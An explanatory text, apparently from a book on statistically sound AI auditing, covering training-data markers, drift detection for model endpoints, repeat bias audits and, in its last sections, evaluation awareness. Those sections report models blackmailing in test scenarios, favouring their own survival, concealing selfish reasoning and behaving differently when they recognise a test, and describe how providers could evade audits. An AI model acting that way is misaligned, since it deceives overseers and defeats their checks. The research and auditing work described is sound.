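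They recommend an experiment that the author sets up before publishing. Suppose a blogger generates 1,000 random strings by the same method, picks one by lottery and hides it on her website. She keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, she measures its loss on all 1,000 and calculates

p = (strings with a loss no higher than the published one's) / 1,000

The published string counts as one of these, so the smallest possible value is 0.1%. The reasoning is the same as in the permutation test on browsers. If the developer never used her website or a copy of it, the published string is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, regardless of how the model works or what else its training data contained.

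The guarantee depends on choosing the string at random and on secrecy. If the blogger picked the string that looked most natural, it might have a low loss even if the model had not been trained on it. She also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and she must add the marker before the developer copies the page.

Even with a valid false-positive rate, the test can miss a website that the developer used for training. The developer may have removed strings that looked like gibberish, or the model may have learned too little from a string that appeared only once. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the developer left the website out.

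*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) uses ordinary prose as the marker instead of random strings, which are easier to filter out. A writer prepares several rewordings of each text, publishes one and keeps the rest. Evidence from many texts can then be combined. Suppose there are 20 texts with two versions each, and a separate coin toss decides which version of each text to publish. A model trained on none of them would favour the published version in 17 or more cases only about 0.13% of the time.

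The comparison of dates and the marker experiment address the same question, unlike most of the YouTube studies. The comparison of dates can't answer it because the auditor can't separate the effect of training from the effect of age.

### When records can replace an experiment

Whether assignment was random matters more than who arranged it. Suppose a developer sets aside a random tenth of a newspaper's archive before training. An auditor who later obtains the lists of used and set-aside articles can compare the model's loss on the two groups. The calculation is the same as before, but the groups' publication dates now match on average, so the auditor can identify the effect of training from the records alone.

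Observational data are enough for descriptive claims, such as how many ChatGPT users have mostly emotional conversations. They may also be the only source on extreme cases. The heaviest user in the OpenAI–MIT trial averaged less than half an hour a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

An auditor can compare platform data with an experiment on the same people to see whether the data can support causal claims. If adjusting the data for topic reproduced the experiment's result for voice and text, the auditor would have a reason to trust that adjustment for similar comparisons of modes. The match would not validate the results on heavy use, because people's reasons for choosing voice may be quite different from their reasons for talking for hours.

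A better way to study heavy use would be to recruit willing heavy users and offer a random half of them a daily time limit. Comparing the two groups would give the effect of the offer. If the offer affected outcomes only by changing how much time people spend with the chatbot, it could also serve as an instrument for that time.

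## Does the audited system stay the same? Detecting drift

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor tested it. Anyone who relies on the result later assumes that the system hasn't changed since. Many companies rent a model from a provider and reach it through an endpoint, an address that accepts prompts and returns answers. The provider can change the system behind that address without telling them.

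In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. By June, GPT-4 seemed to have lost much of its ability to say whether a number was prime.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the test had used only prime numbers. Such a test gives full marks to a model that always answers yes and none to a model that always answers no, although neither can tell primes from other numbers. The table shows how three imaginary models would score.

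| Model | Correct on 500 primes | Correct on 500 other numbers | Correct on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers no | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Right nine times in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An auditor can separate ability from habit by calculating

P(yes | prime) − P(yes | not prime)

This is 0 for the first two models and 0.8 for the third. Replacing the first model with the second would lower the score on primes from 100% to 0% without any loss of ability.

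Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) add in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the March and June models were openly different versions, so comparing them couldn't show whether a model changes while its version stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did report how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, which was 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, according to Kaplan (2026) in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Later studies often left out this figure, without which readers can't tell a change from ordinary variation.

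### Inputs, behaviour and capability

A published rate can change for three reasons, and they call for different responses. The first is that users have started sending different prompts. In the earlier example of two chatbot versions, version A's flag rate nearly doubles when the share of routine chats falls from 90% to 70%, even though the model stays the same. An auditor can rule this out by sending the same prompts each time.

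If the answers to those fixed prompts change, the model's behaviour has changed, but its capability, meaning the best performance someone can get from it, may not have. To find out whether capability has changed, the auditor has to ask in several ways and include questions that neither the model's old way of answering nor its new one would get right.

Behaviour can change even if nobody retrains the model. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions three times. The company blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers the same year. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that these bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their worst they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

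### Comparing two samples of answers

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so getting a different answer in June than in March is only weak evidence of drift. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from two sources and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The auditor can compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones to detect drift, or compare a company's answers with those of the published weights to check whether it is serving an open-weight model faithfully.

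The test needs a measure of distance between two sets of texts. Let k be a measure of how similar two answers are, let p and p′ be two separate answers from the first source, and let q and q′ be two from the second. The distance is

D = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

If the sources are the same, answers from different samples are as similar as answers from the same sample, and D is 0. Suppose a model used to answer a question with yes 80% of the time and now does so 50% of the time. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two old answers match with probability 0.68, two new ones with probability 0.5, and an old and a new one with probability 0.5, so D = 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. A permutation test, like the one on browsers, then shows whether chance could explain a distance this large.

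Long answers almost never match exactly. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers have the same word fragment. This is fast and works with few samples, but it examines each position separately. Suppose a model has to say in two words whether a pill is safe and whether to take it. One version answers "safe, yes" half the time and "unsafe, no" half the time, and another answers "safe, no" or "unsafe, yes" equally often. Both versions use each word half the time in its position, so the measured distance between them is 0, even though the second version recommends the pill only when it calls the pill unsafe.

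In simulations, the researchers used 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. They altered the models in ways that a provider might, such as storing the weights less precisely to save money (quantization) or adding a hidden statistical mark to the text. The test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. It also detected when a model had been trained further on computer code, though none of the prompts involved code. Ordinary retraining therefore tends to change a model's answers on many subjects, which helps an auditor who doesn't know which subjects to test.

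Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published. At the 5% significance level used in the simulations, chance would account for only one or two. Some were further from Meta's weights than a different language model would have been. The test compared each endpoint with a reference at one time, so it doesn't show how often endpoints change.

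### Hourly monitoring

An auditor has to repeat the test often to catch a change soon after it happens, and the cost adds up. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reduced this cost by using the log probabilities that some endpoints return with their answers. These show the probability the model assigned to each of the leading candidates for the next word fragment. A single log probability carries more information than the fragment the model sampled.

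Their method, log-probability tracking, sends the prompt "x" and asks for one fragment in reply. Even an unchanged model returns slightly different numbers each time, because servers process requests in batches and may use different chips. The researchers therefore average each candidate's log probability over many requests and compare the averages from two periods:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for candidate i in the first and second periods, and n is the number of candidates. On 290 altered copies of five small models, the method had a 91.5% chance of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one, compared with 67.0% for the test by Gao and colleagues. It could often detect a single step of further training. Hourly sampling with this method would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for the older test.

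The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints came from companies that host such models. But the 33 endpoints run by OpenAI and xAI also had a lower rate, with one suspected change in a combined 9.7 years of monitoring, compared with 36 in 33.1 years for the other 156. Customers who choose an open-weight model for its stability get it only if they run the weights on their own machines.

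Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues removes this requirement. It uses prompts for which two fragments are almost tied as the model's first choice, which the researchers call border inputs. They query them at the lowest temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses. If z is the score that the model gives a fragment and T is the temperature, the probability of fragment i is

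P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

When two fragments tie for the highest score, the model picks each half the time. Suppose a small update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that fragment's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a handful of requests is enough to detect the change. If one fragment had been ahead by a full point, the model at this low temperature would have chosen it every time, both before and after the update.

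The auditor finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. For most of the commercial endpoints tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. On altered models, the method performed about as well as log-probability tracking. It cost a thirtieth as much as the next best test that reads only the answers. A further trial covered 131 live endpoints.

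### False alarms

Frequent testing produces many false alarms. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, so an hourly monitor would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a stable endpoint, and nearly 83,000 across 189 such endpoints. To keep the chance of any false alarm on one endpoint below 5% over a year, the auditor would have to require a p-value of about 1 in 175,000 from each test. A permutation test that uses random shuffles would need at least that many shuffles every hour to produce a p-value that small.

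Chauvin and colleagues used a simpler rule in their hourly monitoring. They compared each block of 24 requests with the block before it and flagged a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. An S of 1.0 means the candidates' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

This rule should exclude nearly all random fluctuations, but it also excludes small changes that the method could detect in the laboratory. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered an alarm, for example, but this isn't good evidence that OpenAI changed nothing. The researchers also had no independent record of real changes to check the 37 against. When they asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

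### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that the distribution of answers has changed, but not why. A new safety filter, a cheaper copy of the weights, different instructions or a different chip can each trigger one. In one of the 37 cases, the endpoint returned different fragments with the same probabilities, so the company had probably changed how the software converts numbers into text.

An alarm does not show whether the model has become less safe. How a chatbot replies to the letter "x" has no obvious connection to whether it encourages self-harm. With enough samples, a test will also detect differences too small to matter to any user. Chauvin and colleagues therefore recommend using a cheap monitor to trigger a fuller investigation.

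A test that raises no alarm is also only limited evidence that the system has stayed the same. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as equal only if they give the same distribution of answers to every possible prompt, but an auditor can test only a sample of prompts. For example, a provider might change the model's behaviour on questions about medication and leave the rest almost untouched. To detect that change, the auditor would need to have included such questions in the sample.

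A dishonest provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and send them to the original model, or mix the original with a cheaper substitute. Mixing is hard to detect with the distance test because, if a random share s of answers comes from the substitute, the distance D is only s² times as large as it would be with a complete replacement. In the example above, replacing a tenth of the answers rather than all of them would reduce D from 0.18 to 0.0018.

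Zhu and colleagues designed a test to make such evasion harder. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the open-weight model and collects many answers to each prompt, then sends the prompt to the endpoint once. The auditor scores each answer by how unlikely the genuine model would be to produce its wording, and ranks the endpoint's answer among the others. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. The provider is less likely to spot the test because it uses ordinary questions and needs only one request per prompt. It can't be used on a closed model because the auditor has no genuine copy.

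### Measuring a change in safety

To find out whether a change to a system affects its safety, an auditor has to measure safety before and after the change, precisely enough to detect a difference. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a 0.4% rate of harmful answers from a 0.9% rate takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Many studies have far fewer independent replies because they ask the same few questions repeatedly.

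Kaplan's instrument has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than a task needs, and 30 about whether it accepts human oversight. Each question comes in six wordings. A third set contains 35 harmful requests. Another language model classifies the answers. Kaplan tested the instrument on two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't.

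He began with a null test, in which each model answered every question twice with no change in between. He compared 40 versions and settings this way. On self-interest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of them, the number expected by chance.

He then created drift of known strength by training copies of the models on 6,000 medical answers, of which a chosen share, the dose, was subtly harmful. He compared these with a copy trained on correct answers to the same questions. This control matters because any further training can change a model. With its reasoning switched off, for example, the copy of Qwen trained only on correct answers refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original.

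Finally, when Kaplan found no change, he reported the range around zero that contained the 90% confidence interval, so that readers could see how large a change might have gone undetected. The smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning switched on, but for noisier settings it was between 6.5 and 11. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions.

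The results depended heavily on whether Qwen reasoned before answering. The table shows how much lower or higher the model's share of acceptable answers on self-interest was than that of the copy trained on correct advice, and how often the model gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
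|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

At a dose of 75%, an auditor who left reasoning on could truthfully report that any change in self-interest was probably within 3 points. If an operator then switched reasoning off to save money, the model's rate of acceptable answers would be 30 points lower. The weights are the same either way, so the estimand must be defined by the reasoning setting as well as the model.

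A small amount of reasoning produced most of this effect. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the drop was 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points with reasoning limited to 256 tokens, even though the limit usually cut the model off before it had finished. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence. This seemed to reduce the drop, but by much less than real reasoning did, and the evidence for any reduction was weak.

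Kaplan found that in fewer than 2% of replies the model reasoned its way to a selfish conclusion and then concealed it. He thinks the training may have changed mainly how the model answers without reasoning, because the training examples contained none, or that reasoning may restore the effect of the developer's earlier safety training. Training on the same advice with reasoning included would help decide between these explanations.

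The shift also appeared in Qwen's activations. Kaplan read them with reasoning switched off and found that, at the 75% dose, a measure of power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its full-dose value. But training on correct advice had already moved this measure about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model's answers on self-interest any worse. An auditor without the control copy could easily have flagged a harmless update as harmful.

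An overall safety score would also have been a poor guide. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the average barely moved at the full dose, while acceptable answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points. The study covers two small models and drift that Kaplan caused deliberately, so it can't show how often a provider's own updates have such effects. Readings from different servers also varied by up to 3 points, as large as the limit he put on the change at the 75% dose with reasoning on.

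### The same audit a year later

For *Auditing a Moving Target* (November 2026), Mika Facchini ran the same fairness audit three times, in September 2025, in September 2026 and five weeks after that, using 248,400 requests in total. Language models from five providers read a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university.

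Only one of the four original models, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same route in 2026. The first two audits used exactly the same prompts. The table gives some of the differences in the amount invested, in standard deviations.

| Founder's profile | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than ordinary university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
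| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Woman rather than man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| British rather than American university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The model still favoured graduates of elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk from €16,950 to €12,966. A joint test of nine such changes gave a p-value of 0.005, so the overall pattern very probably changed. However, no single change passed a stricter test, which counts the audit's 36 names instead of its thousands of requests because a result that depends on a few names might not hold for others. After correction for testing nine changes, the p-value for the change in the elite advantage was 0.585.

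Facchini can't say what caused the change. OpenAI may have altered how it ran the model, or replaced the model without changing its name. The 2025 records also don't include the model name that the endpoint reported with its answers. The October run shows how much the results move in five weeks. The elite advantage changed about ten times as much over the year as over those five weeks, but the advantage for women changed by the same amount in both periods.

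Other models were less steady. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the model's name did not change. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had varied almost as much between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated each model's run only once, which is not enough to show how much variation is normal.

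All sixteen runs on the original pitch favored elite universities, including runs on the newer models that had replaced the old ones. When Facchini tried six pitches on six models, 33 of the 36 combinations clearly showed the same bias, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The direction of the bias was therefore much more stable than its size.

The preference for elite founders also changed form between versions of DeepSeek's model. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among funded founders, gave the elite ones €30,435 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, but the gap in amounts fell to €9,403. An auditor who tracked only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

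The choice of measure can create apparent drift. From Mistral's older model to its newer one, the advantage rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations but fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The newer model's investments varied much less, so a smaller gap in euros was a larger one in standard deviations.

### For how long is an audit valid?

New York's Local Law 144 lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. By 1 June 2026, Google and Mistral had retired theirs. In May, the company hosting DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the access route used for the audit. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down the fourth in January 2027. A company that had commissioned an audit of any of the first three would have had to change models, or at least how it accessed the model, before the year was up.

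The New York law doesn't cover investment decisions, but employers can buy hiring tools built on the same kinds of model. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their use. In Facchini's reading, the Act doesn't specify how much notice the supplier of an underlying model must give before changing that model.

None of the contracts Facchini found promised that a particular model would stay the same, and their notice periods ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of retiring a model when their published policies said six, though OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance. Some changes appear only in a provider's online notes. Since 8 October 2026, for example, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

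The hourly monitoring found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, which gives a rough idea of how often unannounced changes might occur. If changes occurred at random at that rate, about 58% of endpoints would have at least one in a year. The true figure for a particular company could be much higher or lower, and many of the changes may not have affected anything an auditor measured.

Facchini proposes that a change of model should trigger a new audit, and that every answer should carry a record of the exact model version that produced it. This is better than only auditing on a fixed schedule. But a trigger based on announcements would miss a silent change, and a version record would miss a new safety filter around the same weights. A lightweight drift monitor could catch some changes of both kinds. An annual audit would still be useful, because the applicants can change even if the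 model doesn't.

Facchini also suggests auditing a whole class of models, so that the evidence still applies when one model replaces another. The elite-university results support this for the direction of a bias, but not for a law that depends on a number, such as an impact ratio, because the number changed with almost every new model.

A repeat audit also has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. In the earlier example with 200 applications under the names James and Emma, the gap was 9 percentage points. If the auditor repeated the audit a year later with 200 new applications and found a gap of 3 points, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 3. By Kaplan's rule, an audit of that size can reliably detect only changes of about 13 points or more. A regulator who wants to know whether last year's result still holds should therefore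 specify how much change is acceptable and require enough applications to rule out a larger change.

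## Does a model behave the same when it is tested?

Repeating an audit can show that a system has changed since last year. But every audit in the series is still a test, and the system may behave differently when nobody is testing it. If being tested is the treatment and harmful behaviour is the outcome, the estimand is

P(harm | do(test)) − P(harm | do(real use))

for the same kinds of request in both conditions. A negative value means that tests make the model look safer than it is.

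A test can affect a model's behaviour only through the text the model receives, because the model has no other access to the auditor's purpose. The test requests may be harder or stranger than those of ordinary users, which an auditor can address by choosing more typical requests. The text may also reveal that it belongs to a test, and the model may respond to that, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

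Awareness of being tested can also distort comparisons between model versions, because it is more common in some than in others. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. If awareness makes models more cautious, a new version can score better than an old one without being any safer in use.

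### What a model says about the test

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which models working at a fictional company had the chance to blackmail an executive. One model blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the scenario was real than when it wrote that it was a test. Awareness of being tested may not explain this difference, because the researchers did not assign those statements. The model wrote them in the same reasoning that led to its decision, so they may have followed from what it was already going to do.

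Suppose a model goes through such a scenario 1,000 times. Early in its reasoning, before any mention of a test, it chooses blackmail in 400 runs and rejects it in 600. It then comments on the scenario, but the comment has no effect on what it does.

| | Says it is a test | Says it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Has settled on blackmail | 40 | 360 |
| Has settled against blackmail | 360 | 240 |
| Blackmail rate | 10% | 60% |

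The gap is 50 percentage points, even though the remark has no effect. The bias could also go the other way. A model that had already chosen blackmail might be more likely to call the scenario a test as an excuse, which would make awareness of testing appear to increase blackmail.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) provide detailed observational figures in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. They collected 500 answers from the model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they were especially likely to make it mention a test. Another model sorted the answers by what the reasoning said about the test.

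| What the reasoning said | Answers | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| The user is testing what the model can do | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| The user is testing what the model will refuse | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test, with no purpose given | 1,103 | 77.2% |

An auditor who recorded only whether the model mentioned a test would miss a large difference in compliance between tests of capability and tests of safety. But the request itself is a confounder, since an obviously dangerous one could prompt both a refusal and a remark about safety testing. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore compared answers to the same request. The model complied 32 percentage points more often when it described a test of capability than when it described a test of safety. The raw difference was 37 points. When they also steered the model towards or away from awareness of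 being tested, the difference ranged from 24 to 46 points.

Comparing answers to the same request controls for differences between requests, but two answers can still diverge early. A model already reasoning towards compliance may be more likely to describe the request as a test of its ability to follow instructions.

A model's written statements are also an incomplete record of whether it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models questions from an honesty test and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. They also used a probe to estimate how test-like each prompt appeared to the model. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with the written statements, with a rank correlation below 0.19 for every model. The models may often recognise a test without saying so, but the probe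 may also be responding to something else, such as the style of an exam question, because the tests and the real chats used to check it also differed in subject and style.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models almost never stated that they were being tested in agentic misalignment scenarios. If models often recognize a test without saying so, the runs that an auditor counts as unaware will include many in which the model was aware, which tends to hide any effect of awareness on behavior.

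### Telling the model that it is being tested

The simplest experiment is to add a sentence to the prompt. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, did this while studying how models' values bias their answers. They asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. If p is the share of answers on the good side, then

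bias = 2(p − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, which means that about 90% of their answers led to the good donation. The researchers repeated the experiment on some of the models, adding an opening sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The bias fell in almost every model. It nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and became negative in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

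Because the researchers controlled whether the prompt included the sentence, the experiment identifies the sentence's effect. That effect equals the effect of awareness only if the sentence does nothing except reveal the test. But the sentence also implies that somebody will examine the model's behaviour, and the bet is the only suspicious feature of the prompt. Other additions reduced the bias without mentioning a test. The instructions that Anthropic gives its public chatbot cut the bias by more than half in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A plain request for an unbiased answer helped with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but did little for 4.7, so in 4.7 the sentence about a test probably did more than remind the model to be fair.

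Betley and colleagues also argue that the original bias was unlikely to be a reaction to a suspected test, because the sentence would then have changed nothing. This is persuasive if awareness is all or nothing, but a model that thought the bet might be a test could still react to confirmation that it was. The experiment also measured a skewed guess about giraffes, and the effect on blackmail or help with weapons could be quite different.

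Telling a model that it is *not* being tested works less well. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, models whose instructions said they were in ordinary use still classified the conversation as an evaluation 15 to 55% of the time when asked. Text written in the style of AI researchers raised the figure by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. Asking the question may itself arouse suspicion, so these rates could be too high, but an auditor still can't assume that a model accepts the label. As in a drug trial where many patients don't take their pills, comparing a model's behavior under the two labels measures the effect of the label, which may be much smaller than the effect of believing it.

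### Writing awareness into the reasoning

Researchers can also edit the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Zhuang and Aranguri took 52 of their requests and, for each, one answer whose reasoning didn't mention a test. They replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a short statement about being tested and let the model continue 50 times. Five of the statements described capability tests and six described safety tests. They compared these with a neutral statement that the user was testing the model.

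The wording affected compliance, which differed by 21.9 points between the statement about following complex instructions and the one about the ability to refuse. But the paper contradicts itself on the direction of the effect. In the results section, the safety statements raised compliance by up to 12.9 points and most of the capability statements lowered it. In the discussion, the capability statements led to fewer refusals, which fits the observational figures. With this contradiction unresolved, the experiment is evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't establish which wording makes the model safer. It also compares one kind of awareness with another, so it can't show how the model would behave with no awareness.

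The inserted words may also change behavior for reasons unrelated to testing, as when a sentence that mentions refusing changes how often the model refuses. An auditor could check for this by inserting a matching sentence that doesn't mention a test, such as "The user needs me to follow complex instructions", and seeing whether compliance changes by the same amount.

Removing a thought from a model's reasoning is harder than inserting one, because the model may produce it again. When Zhuang and Aranguri restarted the model just before it mentioned a test, it made the same kind of remark again in 66% of continuations, usually within a sentence or two. They contrast this with work by Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom on another model, Kimi K2.5, in which the remark itself caused the change in compliance.

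Other experiments of this type have produced conflicting results on whether stated awareness affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two of them. Bronson Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that inserting or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

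Both results could be right, because the studies used different models and measured different behaviour. Knecht's result is a good reason not to treat every mention of a test as a sign that the score is wrong. It is weaker evidence that models behave the same in tests as in use, because a model may respond to signs of a test in the prompt and mention the test only afterwards, or never. Editing what it wrote about the test would then change little, even if the test had greatly changed its behaviour.

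### Steering away from awareness

Steering acts on the model's internal state, so it might also affect test awareness that the model doesn't express. Tim Hua and colleagues developed the best-known version in 2025. They derived a steering direction from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt suggested a real user and the other an evaluator. They tested it on a model trained to add type hints (optional labels in code) when it recognised an evaluation. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), steering made this model behave more as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt still contained signs of a test.

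If an auditor steers a model away from awareness that it is being tested and it gives more harmful answers, this shows that the model had been behaving well because of the test only if steering affects the behaviour solely by changing awareness. This assumption is the exclusion restriction, with steering as the instrument for awareness. It is plausible for type hints, which have no obvious connection with anything else the steering direction might change, but much less plausible for harmful requests, because a direction that encodes "this is a test" may also encode "this is suspicious" or "I should refuse".

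Published figures from another experiment show how badly the assumption can fail. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models favoured their own survival. Steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B towards awareness lowered this rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, and raised the share of answers containing words about being tested from 0.8% to 5.2%. If those words captured all the awareness that steering created, the Wald ratio would give its effect:

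(39.9% − 56.7%) / (5.2% − 0.8%) = −16.8 / 4.4 ≈ −3.8

This would mean that awareness lowers the rate of self-preservation by 380 percentage points, which is impossible. Steering must also have changed behaviour in another way, either through awareness that the model didn't express or through something unrelated to tests, but we can't tell which from these figures. Steering in the opposite direction, away from awareness, left the rate almost unchanged, so this experiment gives no sign that the model was hiding self-preservation during the test.

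Feng and colleagues traced the side effects in more detail in the model QwQ-32B. They ranked its neurons, the individual numbers inside each layer, by how much their activity changed when the model's reasoning mentioned a test. They then fixed the top 5,000 at their average activity during the rest of the reasoning. In their main experiments, which also covered three versions of OLMo 3, this reduced the share of runs that mentioned a test from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

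QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs that contained no mention of a test. The drop in written mentions of a test explained only 4 to 10% of the fall in refusals. The researchers then repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that lay along a direction known to control refusal. Mentions of a test stayed rare, but refusals fell only about half as much, which suggests that about half of the original fall came from weakening refusal directly rather than from reducing awareness. The rest could reflect unstated awareness or another side effect.

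Steering vectors that don't target awareness have this problem too. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors reliably change the success rate of attempts to bypass a model's safety training, partly by interfering with refusal. Removing the refusal component helped but didn't fully restore safety. Zhuang and Aranguri cite work by Read and colleagues in which unrelated vectors suppressed awareness just as effectively as vectors designed to do so.

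In the sycophancy experiment mentioned earlier, steering GPT-OSS-20B towards sycophancy raised awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. Awareness was measured by how well the model recognised text in the style of AI researchers, so the experiment didn't measure harm, but it does weaken inferences about motive. A model might behave differently in tests because it is concealing a goal, or because it gives researchers what they seem to expect, and steering didn't distinguish the two. In the same paper, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, further training on sycophantic answers made several models better at recognising tests, with only small increases in misaligned behaviour.

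Awareness of being tested doesn't always change a model's behaviour in the same direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards or away from this awareness, and the resulting changes in compliance with harmful requests varied in size and direction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only weak relationships between a model's ability to detect a test, its tendency to behave differently in one and its response to steering, though it examined the change in behaviour in depth in only one model. Auditors who know that a model can recognise their test therefore still don't know whether the model's score is too high or too low.

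An auditor using steering can look for side effects by applying the same vector to real conversations that the model doesn't treat as tests. The vector has little test awareness to remove in those conversations, so refusals should stay about the same. If they fall as much as they do in the test, the vector is probably weakening refusal itself. The auditor should also try random vectors of the same strength and check that the model still works, since Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering could make Qwen3-32B return empty answers.

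### An evaluator that would not give a verdict

Citing a 2026 Anthropic document, Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one frontier model was misaligned. The model's output included statements that it was being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

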